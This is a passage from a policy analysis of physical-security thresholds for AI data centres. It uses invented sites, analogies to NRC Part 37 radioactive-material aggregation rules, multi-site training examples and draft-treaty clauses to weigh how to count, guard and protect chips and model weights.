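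As a compromise, the authority could measure each type of chip once in a standard test and publish the results, which operators would multiply by their own chip counts. This would correct the rating of a chip like D. But chip D did badly on a model too large for its memory and would probably do much better on a small one, so the authority would have to decide which use of the chips mattered. The list would also need frequent revision as makers improve their software.

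The theoretical maximum is the more workable basis for classifying a site. It probably overstates what a well-run mixed cluster can deliver on one job by about a fifth, and overstates what a badly run one can deliver by much more. A drafter can allow for a typical shortfall when setting the threshold.

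## Deciding which machines on one site count together

In the invented case, Hall 1 holds 4,000 H100-equivalents and Hall 2 holds 1,893, so Site A exceeds the invented threshold of 5,000 only if the halls count together. A drafter can count them together if they share a campus, locked access, a network, or an operator, but these tests often give different results for the same two halls.

| Test | Typical wording | What an inspector checks | Aim it suits best |
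|---|---|---|---|
| Same building or campus | All accelerators at one site count together | Site plans and property records | Finding sites that need a closer look |
| Single barrier | Accelerators count together if breaching one barrier gives access to all of them | Walls, doors, alarms and who holds the keys | Preventing theft of chips |
| Connection speed | Machines count together if the links between them exceed a stated speed | Cable plans, port ratings and switch settings | Limiting the size of a single training run |
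| Common owner or job | Machines count together if one company controls them or they share a workload | Company records, leases, administrator accounts and job logs | Preventing unauthorised use |

### Counting by campus or by company

A campus test is the easiest to apply, because the inspector adds up everything inside the site boundary, but a property line is a poor guide to security. The test would count two vaults at opposite ends of a large campus together, even if emptying one brought a thief no closer to opening the other. It might also separate two halls joined by a tunnel because a public road runs between them.

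The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a similar calculation for radioactive material. Its draft of Part 37 (NRC, 2010) would have required licence holders to add up all the material at a facility to see whether the security rules applied. The final rule (NRC, 2013) required them to add up only the material an intruder could reach by breaching a single barrier. The NRC said its earlier security orders had used the same criterion.

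The final rule also dropped the draft's duties for anyone whose licence allowed a large enough quantity, and covers only those who actually hold that quantity. For AI, the equivalent distinction is between the chips a hall has space and power for and the chips installed in it.

An operator could easily evade a test based on ownership by selling Hall 2 to a sister company. The halls would then have different owners, although the same staff would still use the same doors. The test also sets no limit on distance, so it would include Site B, 60 km away, for a total of 9,859 H100-equivalents.

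Testing whether the halls work on the same jobs has a similar weakness, because operators can use the scheduling software to separate the halls before an inspection and rejoin them afterwards. A better test is whether one set of administrators can control both halls, regardless of who owns them or what they are running. An inspector can check this by finding out which accounts can start, stop and reconfigure the machines.

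### The barrier test for radioactive material

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, radioactive material counts as aggregated if it is "accessible by the breach of a single physical barrier" and the total reaches Category 2, the level at which Part 37's security requirements start to apply. The NRC and 40 states oversee about 80,000 quantities of material at or above that level, so the test is workable on a large scale.

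An October 2019 draft of the NRC's *Implementation Guidance for 10 CFR Part 37*, which Cervera, Coggins and colleagues (2022) later completed, gives worked examples. In one, a licence holder has 0.5 TBq of caesium-137 and 0.3 TBq of americium-241. Each amount is half the limit for that material, so the fractions add up to exactly 1. The security duties apply if the two sources are together, or if they are apart but one breach would give access to both. The duties don't apply if each source has its own independent barrier.

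The draft guidance also explains what can serve as a barrier. The right-hand column of the table gives a rough equivalent for AI hardware.

| Arrangement | The NRC's answer | Equivalent for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Locked drums or lockers, each fixed to the floor or wall | Each can be a barrier of its own | Strong locked racks bolted to the floor |
| Drums that someone could tip over and roll away | Not barriers, so their contents count together | Locked racks on wheels |
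| Portable devices in one locked room or cage | The room or cage is the barrier, and the devices are not | Servers in one locked hall |
| Devices far apart on a large site | Distance can be a barrier if the licence holder proves it | Halls at opposite ends of a campus |
| Several devices on one truck | Everything on the truck counts together, whatever the packaging | Servers in one lorry |

The NRC declines to set a minimum distance between locations. A licence holder who relies on distance must consider how easily someone could move the material, what tools and vehicles are available, how long the trip between locations would take, and whether staff would promptly notice a missing device. The delay created by the distance must compare well with the delay from a lock and chain or a locked cage. On an AI campus, crossing 500 metres of open ground takes about six minutes on foot but less than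 a minute in a vehicle at 40 km/h, so an operator with a lorry parked outside each hall would struggle to justify counting that distance as a barrier.

Sources that are normally kept apart also count together while workers have them in the same temporary storage. The same problem arises when a data centre replaces its equipment. If the operator temporarily stored 126 new servers with eight H100s each in Hall 1 on their way to another site, the hall's total would rise to 5,008 H100-equivalents, just above the invented threshold.

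The definition of "aggregated" leaves a gap if read literally. If a site has a locked gate and a locked front door but no locks on its halls, an intruder must breach two barriers to reach any machine, so an operator could argue that the machines inside are not aggregated. The guidance suggests that this argument would fail, because it treats portable devices in one locked room as aggregated and then requires a second, independent control around them. An AI rule can avoid the dispute by counting machines together unless an adequate barrier separates them.

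### Intruders who gather smaller quantities

Separate locks protect less against someone who has time to open them all. Specialists who protect plutonium and enriched uranium use "roll-up" to mean counting several smaller quantities as one large quantity because an adversary could gather them.

Suppose that each hall's door at Site A resists attack for five minutes and that thieves need ten minutes to load what they want. If an alarm sounds when they start on Hall 1's door, they will get into Hall 2 twenty minutes later. Police who arrive within that time keep the halls separate in practice. If the police need half an hour, or if two gangs each attack one door at the same time, the halls are effectively one target. A roll-up test takes these times into account, unlike a barrier test, but its result can change if the police start taking longer to arrive, for example because the nearest station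 has closed.

The NRC's 2010 draft applied a similar idea to people. It required background checks for anyone with unsupervised access to enough material to "accumulate lesser quantities" into a Category 2 quantity, even if each source was behind its own lock. One critic said this would greatly increase the number of checks or force licence holders to adopt very complex handling procedures. Another said the draft was inconsistent because its examples didn't seem to cover someone with access to several of an organisation's facilities, who could gather material just as easily. The NRC withdrew the idea in 2013, and background checks now depend on the barrier test too.

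The idea may suit data centres better. A technician whose badge opens both halls can reach 5,893 H100-equivalents despite the walls between the halls, and could remove a few chips from each hall every month. The operator can run fewer background checks by giving most technicians a badge for only one hall. A drafter could therefore use roll-up to decide which staff to vet and the barrier test to decide which rooms to guard.

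Roll-up matters less for burglary at this scale because 5,000 H100s in their servers would fill 17 lorries of the size considered earlier. By contrast, the guidance mentions a mobile radiographer, who inspects welds and pipes at customers' sites, with a 60-curie iridium source. That is 2.2 TBq, almost three times the Category 2 limit, and it travels with its owner from job to job. For chips, the total behind a door is a better measure of what a dishonest insider could take over months, or what an armed group could seize by occupying the building, than of what burglars could carry away.

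### Splitting the stock to stay below the limit

An operator can avoid a barrier test by building walls. One company told the NRC that its business depended on keeping its material apart, because its combined stock would always exceed Category 2. The agency replied that the rule did not require the company to bring the material together, and that the duties would not apply if the material stayed apart.

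That answer is reasonable where theft is the concern, since each additional barrier slows a thief down. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bars states from breaking up a covered cluster to escape its limit, because it aims to control what people do with the chips. A new wall in Hall 1 doesn't reduce what an administrator at a keyboard can do with the hall's 4,000 H100s.

Other critics of Part 37 wanted the NRC to consider more than the total. One argued that the sources used in refineries were less dangerous than the rule implied. The agency agreed that a smaller source poses less risk on its own, but said that several stored together were as attractive to a thief as one large source. The same is true of servers, which is a good reason not to exempt a facility just because each of its machines is small.

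Nuclear power companies and waste handlers had more success with their argument that thieves could hardly steal a dangerous quantity of lightly contaminated waste spread over thousands of heavy packages. They gave the example of a 60-car train. The NRC exempted much of this waste from most of the duties. The exemption doesn't cover discrete sources, ion-exchange resins (a filter material), or activated material (made radioactive in a reactor or particle accelerator) that weighs less than 2,000 kg. There is little reason to exempt AI accelerators in a similar way, because although a full rack may be too heavy to carry, a thief can pull out its servers one by one.

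### What makes a barrier adequate

Part 37's definition does not specify how strong a barrier must be. Under the NRC's draft guidance, it should be a natural or man-made structure sufficient to isolate the material, such as one with locked entry points. An inspector of a data centre should also look above and below the door. Many halls have a raised floor with cables or cold air underneath, and a partition that stops at floor level leaves a crawl space. Similarly, the guidance allows an escort to wait outside a room while a visitor is inside only if the room has one exit and no window or ventilation duct that the visitor could use.

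A strong wall without an alarm only slows an intruder down, and on a quiet weekend a slow intruder may still succeed. The conditions that Part 37 attaches to exempt waste would make a useful minimum standard for a wall between two halls:

- A continuous barrier, with entry only through established control points.
- A locked door or gate with a monitored alarm.
- Staff who assess every attempted entry and respond to it.
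- An immediate request for armed police if they find an actual or attempted theft, sabotage or unauthorised removal.

Two locks that open with the same key count as one barrier, because anyone who gets the key can open both. Electronic badges have the same weakness, though it is less visible, because someone who takes over the badge server can open every door it controls. An operator that wants to count two halls separately should have to show that no single key, badge or administrator account opens both, apart from a few emergency keys that set off an alarm when used.

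Barriers also wear out. Part 37 requires licence holders to maintain and test their alarms, but the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes to delete that requirement. The agency argues that licence holders would notice and fix faults because daily operation exercises the systems anyway. This is plausible for a front door that people use all day, but less convincing for a connecting door between two halls that nobody opens for months. If that door's alarm fails, two quantities may have become one without anyone knowing. An AI rule that lets a wall divide a total should therefore keep the testing. The changes the NRC describes do not include the test for whether a barrier separates two quantities. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

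### Connection speed as a test

Walls are a poor guide to what someone can do over a network, so a barrier test for AI misses an intruder who runs jobs in both halls from one console. It also misses a fire in a cooling plant that serves both. Part 37 did not have to cover remote access, because nobody can use or copy cobalt-60 over a network. Its purpose is to prevent theft and diversion, which means moving material to an unauthorised place on or off the site. The NRC explains that protection against sabotage is not part of that purpose, although some of the measures help with it.

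A connection test solves part of this problem, but the speeds in the existing texts are poorly suited to a physical security rule. The next table applies only the link-speed conditions from those texts to Halls 1 and 2. It also shows how long it would take to transfer the one-terabyte model considered earlier over the link at full speed.

| Link between the halls | Executive order: over 100 Gbit/s | Commerce proposal: over 300 Gbit/s | Draft treaty: over 25 Gbit/s in total | Time to copy the model |
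|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cable of 1 Gbit/s | Separate | Separate | Separate | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| One cable of 10 Gbit/s | Separate | Separate | Separate | 13 minutes |
| Four cables of 10 Gbit/s | Separate | Separate | Joined | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| One cable of 200 Gbit/s | Joined | Separate | Joined | 40 seconds |
| Four cables of 100 Gbit/s | Unclear | Unclear | Joined | 20 seconds |
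| One cable of 400 Gbit/s | Joined | Joined | Joined | 20 seconds |

The results for four cables of 100 Gbit/s are unclear because neither American text specifies whether to add up the speeds of parallel cables. The same omission can make it unclear whether servers in a single hall count together. NVIDIA's DGX A100 server has eight 200 Gbit/s ports for connecting to other servers. If the 300 Gbit/s limit applies to each port, none of the 750 servers in Hall 2 connects to another fast enough to count with it, and the largest quantity in the hall would be one server's eight A100s, or 2.5 H100-equivalents. If the limit applies to a server's combined 1,600 Gbit/s, all 750 count together.

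Even with clearer wording, a fixed link speed can overstate or understate how closely two halls can work together, depending on the training method. A single 400 Gbit/s cable would make all 10,000 chips count together under any of the three speed conditions, but if they shared it equally, each would get 0.04 Gbit/s, far too little for ordinary training across both halls. Decoupled DiLoCo, however, trained a model over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and halls joined by such links would count as separate in the table.

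A minimum connection speed is not useful in a guarding rule, because the two network threats that matter most to such a rule can both succeed over slow links. A thief can copy the model over the slowest link in the table in an hour or two. An intruder who sends commands to the machines needs even less speed, because the commands are tiny. Connection speed therefore belongs in a rule about the size of training runs.

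### Classifying Site A

The barrier test is the only one whose answer for Site A depends on the locks.

| Test | Each hall has its own adequate lock | The lobby door is the only lock |
|---|---|---|
| Same campus | 5,893 | 5,893 |
| Single barrier | 4,000 and 1,893 | 5,893 |
| Connection speed, with a link above the limit | 5,893 | 5,893 |
| Connection speed, without such a link | 4,000 and 1,893 | 4,000 and 1,893 |
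| One set of administrators for both halls | 5,893 | 5,893 |

With only a lobby door, Site A exceeds the threshold under the barrier test and needs guards. The operator can avoid this by fitting adequate locks and alarms to both halls, which will usually cost far less than round-the-clock guards. The NRC would accept that, and it improves protection against theft. But Hall 1 alone holds 80 percent of the threshold amount, so the rule should require at least the locks and alarms that justified counting the halls separately. Similarly, a licence holder who divides material to stay below Category 2 under Part 37 must still secure it under another regulation.

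If the same administrators run both halls, adding locks to the halls doesn't change how much hardware an intruder at the administrators' consoles could control. The drafter can therefore calculate two totals and attach different duties to them. The barrier total would determine whether the halls need guards, and the administrative total would determine whether the operator must protect the consoles, network rooms and management cables to a higher standard. Site A would only have to protect its control systems to that standard if its halls had separate locks, but it would also need guards if the halls shared a single lobby door.

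Neither total covers a substation or cooling plant that serves both halls, which the authority would have to designate separately.

An operator can also quickly cut a doorway between two halls. The NRC requires anyone newly subject to Part 37 to give 90 days' notice before aggregating a Category 2 quantity, and to have the protection in place first. The same requirements would suit an operator that planned to remove a wall, merge two badge systems or put two halls under one team of administrators.

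### Shared data centres

Many companies rent space in a building where the landlord provides the power, cooling and entrance, and each tenant keeps its own servers, often in a wire cage. Suppose three tenants in such a building have 2,000 H100-equivalents each. Under an ownership test, each tenant is well below the threshold of 5,000. Under a campus test, the building's total of 6,000 exceeds it. Under a barrier test, the tenants count separately if their cages are strong, alarmed and closed at the top and bottom, but together if a thief could climb over the cages.

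Part 37 puts its duties on whoever possesses or uses an aggregated quantity, so it is uncertain who is responsible when three companies each hold a third of one. A commenter in the NRC's rulemaking raised the related problem that a licence holder at a temporary job site controls its radioactive sources but may not control the site. A data centre tenant is permanently in that position, because it can lock its own cage but can't decide who enters the building.

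The most practical arrangement is for whoever controls a barrier to add up the computing capacity behind it and secure the area if the total exceeds the threshold. In a building with weak cages, the landlord would do this and could pass on the cost in the rent. A tenant with an adequate cage would count only its own machines and be responsible for the cage. Tenants may not want to reveal which chips they own, but they can give the landlord a single figure for their total capacity and send the full list only to the authority, which can check the figure against the list.

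A tenant can also cross the threshold because of its neighbours. If two tenants behind one barrier have 2,400 H100-equivalents each, their total of 4,800 is below the threshold. If one of them adds 400, the total rises to 5,200 and the other must help pay for guards, although it has bought nothing. Leases could cap each tenant's capacity and require notice of any increase. That notice would also give the landlord time to strengthen the cages instead of hiring guards.

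Landlords often keep a master key to every cage so their engineers can deal with leaks and fires. The cages may count as separate barriers against burglars, but not against those engineers, who can reach everything in the building. The NRC had a similar problem with service companies whose staff worked unescorted on customers' radioactive sources, and in December 2009 it ordered the companies to make sure these employees were trustworthy. A rule for shared data centres could likewise require the landlord to vet its engineers, based on the total amount of hardware they can reach.

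Customers who rent machines over the internet do not control physical access to them, so the cloud company should count those machines in its own total, however many customers share them.

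## Deciding whether separate sites count together

In the invented case, Site B holds 3,966 H100-equivalents, about a thousand short of the invented threshold of 5,000. Site A, 60 km away, holds 5,893 if its two halls count together. The chips at Site A can affect how much physical security Site B needs because large AI companies have begun to spread single training runs over several data centres, and a thief at any one of them may find the whole model there. Site A's chips would matter little to Site B's security if each run stayed inside one data centre.

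### Training one model at several sites

Google's engineers report in *Gemini* (2023) that they trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs in several data centres at once. They split the model among the chips within each large group, called a SuperPod, and gave different SuperPods different training examples. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Google trained a later model in a similar way, using several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but the description of the hardware again omits distances and link speeds.

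Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. A dedicated fibre-optic connection links it to a sister site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft says it built the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power.

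Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that another Fairwater building under construction near the Atlanta site will share its "one petabit network". A petabit per second is a million Gbit/s, more than 3,000 times the link speed in the 2024 Commerce proposal. Neither Guthrie nor Microsoft's announcements gave a speed for the long line to Wisconsin. The announcements also don't name a finished model that the two sites trained together, so they are better evidence of what Microsoft has built than of how it has used it.

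Google announced an even larger design in April 2026. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that its new network can connect up to 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. At 134,000 chips per data centre, a million chips would need at least eight data centres. These figures describe the network's capacity, not a run that has taken place.

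### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov imagined a 10-gigawatt training run, which would need more power than any single location in the United States could easily supply. They found 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the country with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and imagined a data centre next to each plant, all connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

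The sites use data parallelism, with shares in proportion to their capacity, and exchange results after every batch. The run is feasible if the exchange takes little time compared with the work:

1. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million batches. To finish in 100 days, the sites have less than five seconds for each.
2. Sevilla and Troynikov allow the exchange about 5 percent of that time, or 250 milliseconds.
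3. Light takes five microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to go round the ring.
4. The model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the sites must pass on about 1.15 petabits, which takes 190 milliseconds at six petabits per second.

The total is just under 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the data centres' construction cost. An ordinary business internet connection would be far too slow for this method. At 10 Gbit/s, it could exchange results within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters.

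The study is a calculation, but there has been at least one practical test over a distance similar to Microsoft's. In May 2025, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. The DiLoCo experiments suggest that much slower links can also work. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus while they can get one, because long links add engineering work and more things that can fail.

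Connecting Sites A and B with 60 km of fibre would add only 0.3 milliseconds of delay each way. At the study's price of about $53,000 per kilometre, burying the cable would cost $3.2 million, or 2.5 percent of the price of the H100s in Hall 1. A drafter should therefore assume that an operator with two large sites in the same region can connect them.

### Four rules applied to Sites A and B

A rule can handle linked sites in four main ways:

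- **Each site alone.** The authority compares each site's own capacity with the threshold.
- **Full addition.** The authority adds all linked sites and holds each of them to the tier of the total, a tier being a band of capacity with its own duties.
- **Addition with a minimum share.** The authority adds the linked sites but exempts any that contribute less than a stated share.
- **Duties by function.** Any site with a full copy of the weights must protect them, while its own size determines its duties against theft and sabotage.

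To compare costs, suppose guarding a site means staffing two posts around the clock, or 17,520 guard-hours a year. Suppose also that the operator has a small Site C, where 80 H100s answer customers' questions, and that all three sites hold the same secret model. The minimum share in the table is 5 percent.

| Rule | Site A (5,893) | Site B (3,966) | Site C (80) | Guard-hours a year | Main gap or excess |
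|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | Guards | No duty | No duty | 17,520 | Nobody has to protect the weights at B or C |
| Full addition | Guards | Guards | Guards | 52,560 | C needs 219 guard-hours per chip |
| Addition with a minimum share | Guards | Guards | No duty | 35,040 | Nobody has to protect the weights at C |
| Duties by function | Guards and weight protection | Weight protection | Weight protection | 17,520, plus the cost of protecting weights | The chips at B have no guards of their own |

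Sites A and B together hold 9,859 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the threshold. Site B supplies 40 percent of this, so any reasonable minimum share would leave it in the total. Site C adds very little to the total, but under full addition it needs as many guards as Site A. Guarding takes about three hours a year per H100-equivalent at Site A, 4.4 at Site B and 219 at Site C.

A percentage is also a poor way to set the minimum share. In Epoch AI's hypothetical network, the largest site accounts for less than 8 percent of the power, so a 10 percent minimum would exempt all 23 sites. Yet even a 300-megawatt site would have about 110,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 278,000 H100s. If a drafter wants an exemption, a fixed amount such as 500 H100-equivalents would be safer. The network's sites would need guards under any of the four rules, because each one alone is more than 50 times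 the hypothetical threshold, so counting them together could only change their tier.

Full addition also conflicts with the barrier test. If a wall divides Halls 1 and 2 and each has its own locks and alarms, the barrier test counts them as two quantities, and neither needs guards. It would be odd to count neighbouring halls separately but add together two sites 60 km apart because a cable connects them. A drafter who adds sites because they share a training run would have to add the halls for the same reason, and the operator would then gain nothing by building the wall.

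### What a break-in at one site exposes

The best reason for counting sites together is that a break-in at one can expose the whole model. With data parallelism, each site normally keeps a full copy of the weights, so the 23 sites in the Epoch AI study would have 23 copies. Site B has 375 servers with eight accelerators each, and every server has enough accelerator memory to hold the one-terabyte model considered earlier. If the authority judges each site alone, Site B has no guards, even though a thief there can take the same weights as a thief at Site A.

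However, this is an argument for protecting weights at sites of any size, linked or not, which a separate trigger for weights already does.

Engineers can also divide the model's layers among sites, so that Site B holds only part of the model. The machines at Site B may still have permission to read saved checkpoints at Site A, and an intruder who controlled those machines could use that permission to get a full copy. The duty to protect weights should therefore apply to any site whose machines can fetch a full copy without approval from someone at another site, even if the site doesn't store one.

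The risk of sabotage is a weaker reason to count the sites together. Synchronous training waits for its slowest part, so cutting the power to Site B could stop work at Site A. Guards at Site B might not prevent this, since the attacker could target a power line outside the fence. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company's Atlanta site relies on a dependable grid connection and has no on-site generators or backup batteries for its GPUs.

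The damage may also be modest. During the training of *Gemini 2.5*, the software dropped groups of chips that failed and kept training at about 97 percent of normal speed. Each interruption delayed the run by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the older method. Losing a whole data centre would be harder to handle than those local failures. But if the same approach worked for Sites A and B, the run could continue after losing Site B, using Site A's 60 percent of the joint capacity.

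There is almost no reason to count connected sites together when the threat is chip theft. Thieves who raid Site B can take only the hardware there, even if a cable links it to Site A. Counting the sites together would have the operator paying for a second guard force because of hardware those thieves cannot reach.

Assigning duties by function fits these risks best. Site B, with 3,966 H100-equivalents, then falls below the threshold for guards, but it must protect the weights of any model the rule covers if it holds or can fetch a full copy. If the same administrators control both sites, their consoles also need the higher standard of protection, because an intruder there could command all 9,859 H100-equivalents, however far apart the sites are.

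The saving at Site B may be smaller than it appears in the table. During a joint training run, the weights are in the memory of machines throughout the hall, so locking one cabinet wouldn't protect them. Protecting them may require strict control of everyone who enters, which is a large part of a guard's job. The saving would be clearer at Site C, where a secure room could enclose all ten servers.

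An authority that cannot check where the model weights are might reasonably add up the hardware at all of an operator's sites above a fixed minimum size, and accept that some operators will guard more than they need to. It should still require protection at smaller sites where operators disclose that they hold the weights.

### Temporary links and rented machines

Microsoft says its network lets it allocate different kinds of AI work dynamically among sites. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel the company would use the same machines for training, generating data and answering users. Two sites might therefore share a job in March, work separately in April and share another in June. If they counted together only while sharing a job, Site B would move in and out of the rule too quickly for its operator to hire guards.

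A rule should count separate sites together if the operator could link them without installing anything new. If the cable and network equipment are in place, the sites count as linked even when software keeps their work apart. Copying data between sites should not be enough to link them. Most companies replicate some data between sites, often just for backup, so the rule could otherwise combine sites that have never run a job together.

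Under duties by function, the operator has to secure Site B before sending the first copy of the weights there, just as a holder of radioactive material must have its protection ready before bringing a large quantity together. Deciding when the duty ends is harder, because an inspector can see that a job has stopped but cannot easily confirm that nobody has kept a copy. The authority could require the operator to record which drives held the weights and how it wiped or destroyed them.

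Renting machines involves two companies, the cloud company and its customer. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Google's network for its new NVIDIA-based cloud service supports up to 80,000 GPUs in one data centre and 960,000 across several sites. A customer could rent some at each of a dozen sites without physical access to any of them. As at a single site, the cloud company should count the machines, and the customer's rented total should not affect the duty to guard them.

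But the cloud company may not know that a customer has uploaded secret weights. The customer should have to declare this before the upload, and the contract should restrict the weights to sites that meet the standard. The cloud company needs only a yes or no, not any details about the model. Where several customers share a network, as OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams do at the Fairwater sites, one customer's declaration is enough to bring a building under the duty.

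### Joint ventures and national borders

Suppose one company owns Site A, another owns Site B, and they train a model together. A rule that counts sites together only if they have the same owner would miss the joint run. Counting all linked sites together would include it, but the company at Site B might then need guards because its partner had bought more chips. If duties are assigned by function, each company protects the copy of the model in its own building, and neither has to pay for more security because the other has grown. The partners should also name one company to report the joint run, so that the authority doesn't receive two incomplete accounts.

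Adding sites together becomes unworkable when they belong to many owners who hardly know each other. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes training across large companies' linked data centres from training over the public internet. If hundreds of owners each lent a few machines to an internet training run, counting all their hardware together would make it one large facility, and every owner would need guards. An authority worried about the resulting model needs a rule about training, since guards at each site would do little to help.

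If Site B were in a neighbouring country, the authority responsible for Site A could not send inspectors to Site B or order its owner to hire guards. It could still count the foreign chips when choosing Site A's tier, but it would have to trust the operator's figures or get figures from the other government, which might regard the location and size of its data centres as sensitive. In this case the authority would not need the foreign figures, because Site A's own 5,893 H100-equivalents are enough to require guards.

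The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes each state responsible for the covered clusters in its jurisdiction and gives an international body every state's registers. When chips cross a border, the sending and receiving states must coordinate the route, custody and receipt with that body. A group of countries could use this approach for physical security without adding together the capacity of sites in different countries. Each country would apply the same standard to the sites on its own territory and tell the others when a protected model was about to arrive.

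### Clauses against splitting and rotating chips

Any threshold gives operators a reason to stay below it. To address this, Article V of the draft treaty allows small stocks of chips to stay outside monitored facilities only if nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for banned training. It also forbids states to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to place covered clusters in declared facilities, or to stop a cluster from counting as covered.

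Scher and colleagues want these clauses because the treaty is meant to stop large training runs, and many small stocks could together support one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that better distributed training methods would weaken limits on cluster size, and suggests a memory cap for unmonitored clusters or a lower size limit as possible responses. Splitting hardware between sites is less of a problem for a physical security rule, because when an operator actually moves half its chips to another city, a thief at either site can steal fewer of them.

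The clauses depend on whether an operator meant to defeat monitoring or evade a requirement, which is hard to prove because an inspector can see where the chips are but not why someone put them there. Operators have many legitimate reasons to spread out. Microsoft cites land and power. Epoch AI adds that American requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, and that electricity companies often prefer several smaller customers to one huge one. The drone strikes in the Gulf are another reason. An operator whose site has dropped below the threshold could support almost any of these explanations with real documents, and the authority might need an internal email or a whistleblower to show a different purpose.

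The draft treaty avoids the same difficulty elsewhere. It presumes that anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits aims to create artificial superintelligence, so nobody has to prove it. It has no such presumption for splitting chips. However, other parts of Article V make motive less important:

- The register must list the serial numbers of chips in covered clusters where these are available, so inspectors can follow individual chips from one site to another.
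- The international body must approve a transfer before it happens, and inspectors may watch it. The body can therefore ask for reasons while the chips are still in their old location.
- States may not house chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and must consolidate them further if the body asks. This depends on the number of places and not on anyone's purpose.

A national guarding rule could adopt the register and the advance notice, but a limit on the number of sites would be hard to justify because it would override ordinary business decisions and could leave more of a country's computing exposed to a single attack.

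The rule could also keep a site's duties in force for a fixed period, say 12 months, after its total falls below the threshold, unless the authority has approved the change. This would remove most of the benefit of a brief reduction, and no one would have to prove a motive. An honest operator with two round-the-clock guard posts might have to staff them for up to 17,520 unnecessary guard-hours, so the authority should decide quickly when chips have clearly left permanently, for example after a sale to an unrelated buyer who has registered them.

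## Setting and revising the threshold

So far, the invented threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents has had no argument behind it. A drafter who has to defend such a number can work it out in five steps:

1. Name the harm that the guards should prevent, or the capability that an intruder should not get.
2. Convert it into computing capacity.
3. Estimate how many facilities exceed that capacity and what guarding would cost each of them.
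4. Check that the authority can find facilities of that size.
5. Choose between a single line and several tiers.

The results can conflict, because a threshold low enough to prevent the harm may cover facilities that nobody can find or whose guards would cost more than their chips.

### Converting a harm into capacity

If the concern is an intruder who uses the machines, the conversion needs a number of operations and a time limit:

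H100-equivalents = operations needed ÷ (operations per H100 per day × days before someone stops the intruder)

An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed completes about 8.55 × 10^19 operations a day. The table applies the formula to four amounts of training compute. The first two are limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also give the figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

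| Training the intruder wants to complete | Operations | Stopped after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of an existing model, up to the treaty's limit | 10^23 | 1,170 | 167 | 39 |
| A new model, up to the treaty's limit | 10^24 | 11,700 | 1,670 | 390 |
| A model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 35,100 | 5,010 | 1,170 |
| A run on the scale of the largest in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million | 836,000 | 195,000 |

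A possible justification for the invented threshold of 5,000 H100s is that an intruder who went unnoticed for a week could use that many to repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A drafter who worries about smaller runs, or expects slower detection, would choose a lower number. The results range from 39 to 5.8 million, so most of the argument about a threshold is about which harm to prevent. Detection speed matters as much as size, because an operator that notices intruders twice as fast can hold twice as many chips at the same risk.

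For chip theft, the calculation starts from what a thief could sell or what a forbidden buyer could do with the stolen hardware.

### How the draft treaty arrived at 16

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is the most fully explained number available. Scher and colleagues matched it to the treaty's training limits. Running at half their peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, the point at which the treaty would require approval for a training run, and about two years to reach 10^24, the point at which it would ban one. The limit would therefore make a banned run on an unmonitored cluster very slow, but it would not prevent a small unapproved one.

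The limit also had to be high enough to exempt hobbyists, few of whom own $500,000 worth of chips, and to let inspectors find the clusters above it. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Clusters over the limit would therefore be easier to find if it were higher than 16, but a low limit is better for preventing secret training. They call the numbers in the draft best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to 8, which would double both training times.

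Some critics argue that a threshold of 16 H100s is far too low. Running at half their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to complete 5 × 10^26 operations, and about 1,000 years with 8-bit numbers. Models trained on that scale have not caused a catastrophe, so these critics think the limit could be looser. For example, 64 H100s would still take about 50 years at 16 bits if better methods cut the work to a tenth.

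The reply is that the treaty aims to prevent runs 500 times smaller because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold fall each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 after 5.7 years at the slowest of these rates, or after about 18 months at the fastest.

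This reply is persuasive if training methods keep improving, but the treaty would also ban much of the research that improves them. If that ban worked, 64 H100s might be safe for a long time, so the lower limit is partly a precaution in case the ban fails.

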